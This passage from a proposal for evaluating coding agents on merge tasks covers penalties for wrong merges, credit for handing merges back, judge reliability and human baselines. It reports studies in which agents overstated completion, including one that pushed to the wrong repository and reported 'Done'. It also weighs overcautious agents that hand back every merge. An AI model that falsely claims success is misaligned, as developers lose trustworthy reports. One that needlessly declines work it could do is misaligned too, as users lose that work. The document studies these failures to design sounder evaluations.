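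Yang and colleagues compared agents' individual claims with records of real programming sessions. In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request still had conflicts.

The 80% figure is closest to the proposed measure because it covers only runs in which something was missing. It ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, so the rate on everyday work may be lower. Both companies have since released newer models.

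Developers do notice inaccurate reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something. Objections became less common over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reports grew. Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. All nine false reports that Wang and colleagues found were claims of completion, and none of the admissions of partial failure turned out to be false.

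A language model can help label the summaries, but it shouldn't decide whether the merge worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of whether an agent had falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the main benchmark, partly because confident closing language misled them. In the proposal, the tests establish what is missing, and the model only checks whether the summary mentions it. Its labels would need to be compared with human labels, like any other judge's.

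A summary will omit some losses because the agent never noticed them. An agent that accepts Git's merge of the price cache probably doesn't know that prices can go stale. The results should therefore separately list the losses visible to the agent, for instance because it deleted the code itself or saw a test fail.

### Objections

The tests are incomplete, so a merge that passes is only plausible. The builder can at least check that the tests detect the four faults by making faulty copies of each task's reference merge, such as one without left's change and one that breaks the joint rule, and confirming that the matching set of tests fails on each copy. Some wrong merges will still pass, so people should read a sample of the passing ones. If 10% of those were wrong, X would have 63 right and 27 wrong, and Y would have 54 right and 12 wrong. At k = 3, their scores would fall to 0.09 and 0.30.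 Y would still be ahead, but X would save hardly any work.

**The intent is ambiguous.** Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the request had left out something important. So two people check each task in advance. If they find that the information doesn't determine an answer, the task doesn't count toward the effort score. If they disagree, the builder should clarify the task or drop it.

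On tasks where an agent should hand the merge back, it should get credit only for asking the right question, such as "Does tax apply before or after the discount?", and not for just reporting that the changes conflict. The grader could then answer and let the agent finish the merge. Agents may not be good at asking such questions yet. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents could question a client about incomplete requirements, and the models uncovered on average only 34% to 54% of what the client had initially left out.

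**Credit for handing merges back encourages too much caution**, so an agent that hands back every merge scores 0. If an agent has a probability p of getting a merge right, attempting it carries an average penalty of (1 − p)k, where k is the penalty for a wrong merge. Handing it back carries a penalty of 1. Attempting is therefore worthwhile when p is above 1 − 1/k, which is 67% at k = 3 and 90% at k = 10. The instructions should state k because the agent needs it to decide whether to attempt a merge.

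To test whether an agent's caution was justified, the grader can also ask for its best attempt at every task it handed back and score those attempts separately. Shen similarly uses one prompt that forces a resolution and another that lets the model decline. Suppose 16 of Y's 34 attempts were correct, or 47%. Y was then right to hand back these tasks as a group at k = 3, but too cautious at k = 1.5, where the threshold is 33%.

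**There is no human baseline.** Without one, the scores can show that one agent is better than another, or better than plain Git, but not whether any of the agents is as good as a programmer. To get a baseline, evaluators should give some of the tasks to developers, with the same repository and information as the agent and a time limit. The developers should be new to the code, as the agent is, so their results would probably understate what the original programmers could do.

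The same study could provide a first estimate of k. Some developers would resolve merges that an agent had handed back, and others would find and repair the faults in its wrong merges without being told what was wrong. Dividing the average time for the second task by that for the first gives k for the developers' labour. This estimate leaves out any harm to the program's users before someone finds the fault, so k would be higher if it included that harm.
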